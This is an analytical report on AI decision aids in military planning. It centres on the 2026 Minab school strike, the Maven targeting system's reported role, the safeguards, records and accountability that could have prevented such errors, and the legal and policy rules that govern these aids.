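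Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed in the school strike, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Amnesty International's study of satellite images showed that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International (2026) also found that the strike hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base.

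In its September report, a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and likewise rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission found that Iran's own government had committed crimes against humanity, so bias toward Tehran seems unlikely (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026)). President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

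The explanations for the error come mostly from anonymous officials. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike. The newspaper also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why records of a naval base were out of date.

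In June, Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site as early as 2019. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's remarks and that American intelligence systems were not connected, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026). In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had repeatedly ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

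Bloomberg's later account of the unpublished Pentagon review gives the most detail on Maven's role. People involved in the review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some people at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists that took hours in earlier wars now took minutes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's account, adds that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and that Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

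Others have reported the same cuts. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission. Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* quotes an NPR report that Central Command had one person working on civilian casualties when the war began. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken that person 50 ten-hour days.

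These accounts are largely consistent, but several news organisations may have interviewed the same few people. Some of those people may also have reasons to blame the software, another agency or the political leadership.

The Pentagon's findings would help settle this. They reached Central Command in April, but an official told reporters that the failures went back years and needed further examination (Egypt Independent). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the site of the school, so the inquiry was not needed to establish that. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. In late November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unpublished.

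Maven's exact part is also unresolved, and at least three versions are compatible with the public evidence:

- Analysts had listed the school as a target years earlier, and Maven only displayed the entry. A staff without Maven could then have made the same mistake with the same records.
- Maven moved the school up the list. It would otherwise have been one of many old entries that nobody planned to attack on the first day.
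- Maven reproduced the records faithfully, but worked so fast that nobody did the checks that used to happen while people compiled the list by hand.

Bloomberg's account fits the second and third versions best, but does not show what planners would have done without the software. The New York Times reported that investigators also examined whether any AI model or data program was to blame, and that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, but it is unclear whether the school was among them (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*). David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement does not establish what that person knew about the building.

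Officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, so the public evidence does not support dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets and concluding that each decision took 86 seconds. If anything, the long preparation makes the error harder to excuse, because planners could have checked a fixed site such as a school well before the war.

### Which safeguards could have caught the error

The table below is inference and depends on the reported causes being correct. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures would have saved the school.

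| Safeguard | How it could have helped | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated record blocks a target until a named officer accepts it | Officials could not have simply ignored the alerts | A hurried officer might have accepted hundreds of records in a row |
| Analysts' notes travel with the record | The 2019 note would have reached the planners | Planners might have missed it among years of other notes |
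| Someone checks each target against a source outside the military database | Recent images or public maps might have shown a school | The outside source might have been old or wrong too |
| A specialist in civilian harm reviews targets | Such a specialist looks for schools as part of the job | One specialist could not have reviewed 1,000 targets |
| The headquarters attacks no more targets than it can verify | Planners would have had time to look at the building | Commanders might have lifted the limit for the first day of a war |
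| Testers plant outdated records in an exercise | The results might have shown that staff ignored alerts | People tend to check more carefully in an exercise |

The outside check looks strongest because it is the only one that could have exposed the error without relying on an alert, a note or a specialist's suspicion. It is also supposed to be routine. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that staffs commonly rely on outdated images, but that a first image and its accompanying intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target.

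A rule that a person must approve every strike would probably have made no difference. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommends that armed forces never base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. This is sensible, but a headquarters could claim to comply even if an officer only glanced at the list. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

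### What Central Command changed

By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public information about civilian activity near a target, and tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting on these changes, adds that Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases.

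If an analyst using Maven discovers that a "barracks" is a school but nobody corrects the database, the wrong entry can reappear in the next plan or reach a headquarters that uses different software. Adding more flags won't help much if officials ignored the earlier ones, as CNN's sources said they did. Central Command would need to make someone responsible for clearing each flag and give that person enough time to do it.

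Still, there is a good case that AI checks can reduce harm. Suppose a staff has 1,000 planned targets, 10 of which are civilian buildings. A program compares all of them with recent images and public maps. It flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Analysts then have 58 sites to examine closely instead of 1,000. At an hour each, a small team could finish in a day or two. The two missed civilian buildings remain on the list, so the staff can't assume an unflagged target isn't civilian. And if the program takes its facts from the same database as the target list, it may flag none of the 10.

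Minab may even support this case. If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was old, and people overrode the warning. That would be a reason to give some automatic checks more power over planners, such as the power to block a target.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In Lewis's experience, such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results, because a force that doesn't measure the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

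### Maven's early years in Somalia

Outsiders have tried to measure those effects. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when American special forces there began using Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle Airbase. It concludes that civilian harm increased, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

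This is evidence against any claim that Maven made these strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. For example, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived.

The number of strikes matters too. If strikes rise from 10 to 40 a year and the number that harm civilians rises from two to eight, total harm quadruples though the risk per strike stays the same. A defender of the software would point to the risk per strike, while people living in the area would care more about the total. Both figures are relevant because faster target planning may be one reason for the extra strikes.

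A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, but the armed forces could. They could also introduce the next version at some headquarters a few months before others and compare the two groups during that time.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows how better detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. The software detected the vehicle but did not establish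 who was in it, and if nobody had noticed the vehicle, it would probably have driven on.

### Training and planning without the aid

Most software training teaches people how to operate the software, but planners also need to see how the aid fails. A short course for the evacuation staff could have officers look for ten real errors the aid has made, then explain how each one arose. The course needs new examples after every major update. Training may be one reason the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Commanders need some of this training too, because they set the tempo and can leave their staff too little time to check the aid's output.

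A staff should also plan without the aid regularly, perhaps for one full day every three months. This keeps planners in practice, shows how far their skills have faded, and prepares them for a day when the network fails or the enemy jams it. Few headquarters can spare a full day during an operation, but an officer can still calculate one randomly chosen bus schedule by hand each day before opening the aid's version. This practice also lets the staff estimate how often the aid makes serious errors. If 90 daily comparisons reveal no serious error in the aid's schedules, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3.3% of the aid's schedules contain one, provided that the work has stayed much the same.

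### Limits on use

A headquarters can list the kinds of mission for which it has tested the aid and let the aid rank options only for those. For any other mission, the aid may still search documents and do arithmetic. Permission to rank options should expire, say after six months, unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. Otherwise, the permission will rest on tests done with earlier staff and an earlier version of the software.

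Planning staff can set the limit on volume by dividing the reviewers' total available time by the time needed to review one plan. Three reviewers who each have six hours a day and need 45 minutes per plan can check 24 plans a day. If one leaves, the limit falls to 16. A commander who still wants 24 must either find another reviewer or openly accept that eight will go unchecked. Without a limit, the two remaining reviewers would probably spend less time on each plan.

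A limit like this will sometimes leave planners worse off. If the enemy is an hour from the town, for example, an unchecked route may be better than no route. In such cases, the commander should be able to lift the limit for a stated period, with the reason on record.

### Reporting incidents

A headquarters can learn from the many errors that planners catch before anyone is harmed. If an engineer notices that the aid has used an old survey, for example, the error report should give the software version, the data the aid used, what it recommended, who noticed the error and how. Officers will report more errors if their superiors don't punish them for honest mistakes.

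A headquarters has to send its fault reports outside, because every brigade with the same version of the aid may have the same fault, and only the manufacturer can repair most faults. The full reports may have to stay classified, since an enemy could learn from them where the aid is weak, but other users still need a short warning within hours.

The 2019 note about Minab suggests that writing something down is not enough, so whoever receives a report should have to answer it by correcting the record, warning other users or explaining why neither is necessary. The headquarters can then count the reports left unanswered for more than a week. It should also look for errors that planners missed. After the evacuation, someone should compare the passenger list with the people who arrived and ask residents what went wrong, because a family that never reached the bus stop will not appear in the aid's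 log.

### Re-testing after an update

An update that only corrects a spelling mistake on a menu needs little testing, but one that replaces the model needs almost as much as a new aid. For updates in between, the headquarters can run the old and new versions on the same past cases, including some the manufacturer has never seen. Testers then look at where the answers differ, because comparing average accuracy alone would miss an update that fixes travel times but drops constraints. They then give the staff a practice case with the same kinds of errors planted in it.

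Security updates are an exception, because delaying them for testing may leave the network open to attack. The headquarters can install them at once and switch off the rankings until it has finished testing.

### Authority to switch the aid off

Any officer who sees a warning sign should be able to stop the aid from making new recommendations without asking permission. If only the commander can do this, an officer who has doubts in the middle of the night will probably wait. Restarting the aid should be harder. The commander should decide, after hearing from someone who did not choose the aid and does not depend on its success.

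The aid should stop automatically after serious harm, pending a review. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has been speeding up the path from data to strike without any rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Commanders may object that a pause during a war helps the enemy, but a narrow pause would partly answer this objection. After an error like the one at Minab, for instance, the headquarters could stop using recommendations based on old records and continue with targets that people had recently verified.

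Switching the aid off can also cause harm if the staff have nothing to replace it. With 40 buses on the road, the drivers and the officers at the junctions still need to know who goes where. The evacuation staff should print the approved schedule every hour and keep a marked paper map, so they can continue directing the convoy while someone finds out what is wrong with the software.

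## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

After a serious error, people will ask who was responsible for the plan. A headquarters has to settle that in advance, because responsibility for a judgement can be traced only to someone who understood it when the staff made it and knew they were responsible for it.

### A name for each class of decision

Anyone the headquarters names also needs the knowledge, time and authority to do the job. In the evacuation, the roles might look like this.

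| Class of decision | Who answers for it | What they must know | Time they need | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the aid and accepting its defaults | Programme manager | What each default does, including the four-hour limit on routes | Weeks before delivery | Refuse delivery or demand a change |
| Approving a version for use | Officer in charge of testing | Which missions the tests covered | A day or more per major update | Keep the old version |
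| Relying on a record of a bridge or road | Engineer officer | What can damage a bridge, and how fast | 15 minutes per record | Stop the ranking; send someone to look |
| Filters and criteria | Operations officer; the commander for the weights | What each filter removes | Half an hour | Restore an option |
| Boarding order | Civil affairs officer | Who can't walk, and who needs a carer | A call to the hospital | Change the order |
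| The plan as a whole | Commander | Which facts every option depends on | An unhurried look before the briefing | Choose, reject or postpone |

The time column is the easiest to ignore. Suppose the aid relies on 12 old records of roads and bridges, and the engineer officer has one hour to check them. At 15 minutes each, the officer can check four and can't fairly be held responsible for the other eight. The staff can find a second engineer or drop the roads that depend on those eight records. Otherwise the commander has to accept the eight records unchecked and should be held responsible for that choice.

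An officer who lacks what the role needs should be able to say so in writing and decline it. Whoever orders the work to go ahead anyway then takes over the responsibility. Headquarters work around the clock, so the engineer who accepted a survey at nine in the evening may be asleep when the road report changes at three. At each handover, the outgoing officer should list the judgements still open, and the incoming officer should accept them by name.

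*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on Pentagon policy by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes a simpler arrangement in which one specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement where AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This leaves no doubt about whom to ask. But one person is unlikely to understand the database, the software and the bridge, and may have no power to correct any of them. Several people with limited roles, under a commander who answers for the whole, meet the tracing condition better, provided that only one of them is responsible for each judgement.

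### When the last approver takes the blame

People tend to look for fault near the end of a process. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that placing a human at the end gives only the appearance of control and draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

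By merging steps, decision aids leave the final approver with all of the formal responsibility but less and less ability to exercise it, until that ability is lost. ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* cites researcher Arthur Holland Michel's finding that one system can combine several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user then decides only whether to rely on the system, and that decision gets harder with every step the system absorbs.

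After the strike on the school in Minab, an internal US report is said to have called the misidentification a common human error in wartime. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) objects that this label overlooks the collection, analysis and classification that came before the final decision, any of which an AI system may have influenced. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also argues that asking only whether the AI made a mistake is too narrow, since AI can amplify an organisation's existing failures.

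Blaming the wrong person leaves the real problem uncorrected. If the convoy gets stuck because of the four-hour limit and the army responds by dismissing the commander, the limit stays in the software of every other brigade.

A commander can also blame the system, saying that its data was wrong and nobody could have known. An inquiry can treat everyone fairly by asking whether each person in the chain could have known about the problem, had time to find out, and could have changed anything. The database administrator who imported the survey without its date could have known that dates matter and kept this one. The commander could have asked whether both routes used the same bridge. If both had the time, both are at fault, and the fault of one does not reduce the fault of the other.

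Officers also learn from how inquiries treat disagreement with the aid. An officer who follows bad advice can blame the software, while one who overrules good advice has no such excuse. If the army punishes only the second mistake, its officers will soon follow all of the aid's advice. An inquiry should therefore judge both mistakes by what the officer could reasonably have known, and the staff should record its reasons for accepting important advice as well as for rejecting it.

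### A decision record for the evacuation

The record below is invented. It covers one evening, at the end of which the commander chooses the northern route.

| Entry | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, in use for nine days; manufacturer's four-hour limit switched on | Software |
| Data and dates | Bridge survey, 168 hours old; traffic count, 3 hours old; division's order, 2 hours old | Software |
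| Options shown | Northern route, river route | Software |
| Options filtered out | Hill road (5 hours), removed by the four-hour limit | Software |
| Staff's view before the advice | Two planners prefer the northern route | Planners |
| Advice | Northern route first, for time and expected casualties | Software |
| Acceptances, with reasons | 21:14, engineer officer accepts the old survey: "No damage reported" | Engineer officer |
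| Overrides, with reasons | 21:40, civil affairs officer moves 60 patients to the first trip: "Ward generator has fuel until dawn" | Civil affairs officer |
| Unresolved doubts | Transport officer asks whether anyone has seen the bridge this week; no answer | Any officer |
| Time spent | Survey open for 40 seconds; route comparison open for 11 minutes | Software |
| Approval | 22:05, northern route | Commander |

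Suppose the first bus reaches the bridge at half past five and can't cross. An inquiry can quickly establish from the record that the survey was a week old, that the engineer officer accepted it within a minute, and that the commander never saw the hill road. It can also find out who left the limit switched on, and warn other brigades that use the same setting.

The inquiry can also rerun version 4.2 on the same data without the limit, repeating the run many times because the answers may vary. If the hill road comes first in 45 of 50 runs, the limit probably kept it from the top of the list, although the commander might still have chosen the northern route. The inquiry can do this only if someone has kept the old version, so the contract should require the manufacturer to keep it even after replacing the model.

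No record can establish whether the approver thought about the decision. The engineer officer may have spent 40 seconds on the survey because they had driven over the bridge two days earlier. The commander may have had the comparison open for 11 minutes while talking on the telephone about something else. Written reasons help a little. "Ward generator has fuel until dawn" includes a fact that was not on the screen, so the civil affairs officer must have learned it elsewhere, but anyone could write "No damage reported" without looking. Reasons are very weak evidence of thought if the same sentence appears under 60 acceptances or if the aid drafted them, so the software should mark pasted or generated text.

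The record will also omit whatever nobody entered, such as a corridor conversation or the flood that weakened the pier. Investigators need interviews to learn about these things, and they can use the record to jog or correct people's memories.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve *reasoning traces* as well, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace might show that the aid left the hospital road out of its analysis. But a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, which is presumably why they also suggest making faithful traces a condition of purchase. Until models can produce such traces, an inquiry should treat a trace as a lead to follow up.

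### The burden, and who may read the record

Filling in the whole form for 60 decisions a day, at ten minutes each, would take officers ten hours. But the software can fill in most entries. If officers write only their names and reasons, and only for the five judgements that could wreck the plan, they need perhaps three minutes per judgement, or 15 minutes a day. The software can log the other 55 decisions by itself.

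Fear of punishment may damage the record more than lack of time. An officer who expects a court martial is unlikely to record doubts. The US Air Force partly avoids this problem after crashes by holding a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, and a separate accident investigation, which collects evidence for legal and disciplinary use. An army could similarly protect the "unresolved doubts" entry, but some useful evidence would then never reach a court.

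Secrecy can justify restricting access to a record, but not failing to keep one. The full version can stay classified, with a copy kept outside the headquarters where its officers can't alter it. Inspectors with clearance can read the full version, and the public can get a summary of which data was old, which safeguard failed and what the army has changed. Armed forces are most likely to fall short on the public summary. Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (June 2026) that the public was no closer to learning from US authorities why the strike had happened or who was responsible.

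Residents' privacy is a reason to record less. The aid is supposed to delete the passenger list 72 hours after the last bus arrives, which would be pointless if the decision record kept the names. The record should therefore contain the number of patients and the rule that set the boarding order. A family that asks why their grandmother was on the second trip could learn what the rule was, but perhaps not how the staff applied it to her.

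### What the law asks of people who plan an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which includes the staff as well as whoever gives final approval. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of Minab from March 2026, notes that states widely recognise the article's duties as customary law. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, take all feasible precautions in how they attack, and refrain from attacking if they expect excessive civilian harm. The article also requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations, which would cover the evacuation convoy too.

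What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A staff with ten minutes to deal with a moving rocket launcher can do less than one with months to study a building. In Minab the site was fixed, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school. According to Just Security, the use of data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

According to the analysis, targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share that duty, and a lawyer who reviewed a file based on the old classification would not have found the error. Legal review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the lawyer can consult another source. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) connects intelligence analysis to three legal judgements: whether a target is military, whether an attack is proportionate, and which precautions work. One wrong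 database entry can thus cause errors in all three.

Whether a strike broke the law, whether it was a war crime and whether a particular person is guilty are separate questions. On the first, the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough, so the argument is about how reasonable it was to trust the old record. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. The United States is not a party to the treaty. Just Security considers a conviction unlikely if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school.

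It presents American military law as a more realistic route, since *dereliction of duty* requires only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. However, the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian who maintained the database or an engineer who set a default at the manufacturer. Military justice can therefore more easily punish those near the end of the chain than some of those who made the early choices.

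Later reports may change this assessment. If officials ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, as CNN's sources said in July, the case for dereliction is stronger. That would add less to the case for a war crime, because an alert that a record is old doesn't show that the building is a school.

Legal commentators have criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasons for believing that the strike was a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack that kills civilians. This is partly because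 so much depends on what people knew at the time, which a decision record preserves.

According to the ICRC, humans must make the legal determinations, and relying on a single aid's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to be enough. One scholar, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, interprets the duty to verify targets as also covering the accuracy and reliability of the aid. A commander can hardly audit a language model, so in practice they would have to rely on test results for the version in use and the kind of mission being planned. Those results therefore belong with the decision record.

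States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, which will be hard if their armies keep no record of what their software recommended.

### Rules on decision aids at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised substantially in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in their memo, the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, because such software does not fire weapons. This is an odd place to draw the line, since the directive covers a homing missile that attacks the target an officer has selected but not the software that put the target at the top of the officer's list. Rosen and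 Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the assumption that an aid preserves human judgement as long as a person takes the final step.

Its proposed revision would add the named individual, the logs, a human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and a legal review of the aid as a "means or method of warfare". In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for a more modest update, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, which could later cover planning aids. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

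International commitments cover decision aids more broadly but ask for less.

| Commitment | Binding? | Does it cover decision aids? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | No | Yes | Lawfulness, clear human responsibility, traceability, reliability, the ability to switch a system off, and less bias |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | Yes | Oversight by senior officials, auditable methods, testing, and training against automation bias |
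| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | No | Yes | Respect for international law, and further discussion |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Not if their use is exclusively military | Logs and human oversight for high-risk civilian systems |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, which more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024. Neither the declaration nor NATO's principles specify what a decision record must contain or how much time a reviewer should have. The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons are limited to weapons that select and attack targets, so they don't cover an aid that only makes recommendations.

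After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even minor decisions and the second only the launch of major operations, but a commander could arguably satisfy both by signing a plan without reading it.

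Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a much narrower agreement to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

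### Whether decision aids need binding rules of their own

Supporters of new rules point to the gap in the directive. Aids already shape decisions to use force, and general duties such as "everything feasible" don't explicitly require a programme manager to keep old versions or a chief of staff to limit the number of plans per reviewer. Forces may also abandon voluntary principles under pressure, because a force that slows down to check its targets fears losing to one that doesn't. A shared rule would reduce that fear if each side believed the other was following it.

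Opponents of new rules can reply that existing law already binds people whatever tools they use. If officers in Minab failed to verify a school that was visible in public images, they broke a rule that has existed for decades, and a new rule might not have prevented the failure. Under the law, commanders are also expected to consider all available information. The ICRC urges caution but accepts that well-designed aids may help them do so, and strict licensing could keep such aids from staffs that need them.

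It makes more sense for the rules to cover any recommendation that could expose people to serious danger than to cover all decision aids or only targeting software. The term "decision aid" includes both a spreadsheet of fuel loads and a program that ranks people to kill. Covering every aid would require too much paperwork for the spreadsheet, but covering only targeting software would leave out the evacuation aid, whose error could strand 4,000 people.

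Even then, some rules would be impossible to follow, such as one requiring human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. For 1,000 targets, spending ten minutes on each at each of the four phases from target development to execution would take 667 hours. A headquarters in a hurry would sign off on targets without reviewing them. Compliance would be harder to fake if the rule were instead to attack no more targets than the staff can verify, because an inspector could compare the number of targets with the hours the reviewers worked.

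A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a foreign staff questioned its software, and few governments would hand over their decision records. For now, the case for binding domestic rules is stronger, because an inspector with a security clearance can read the records. An army could start by refusing to buy any decision aid that can't report its version, the dates of its data and the options it has filtered out.
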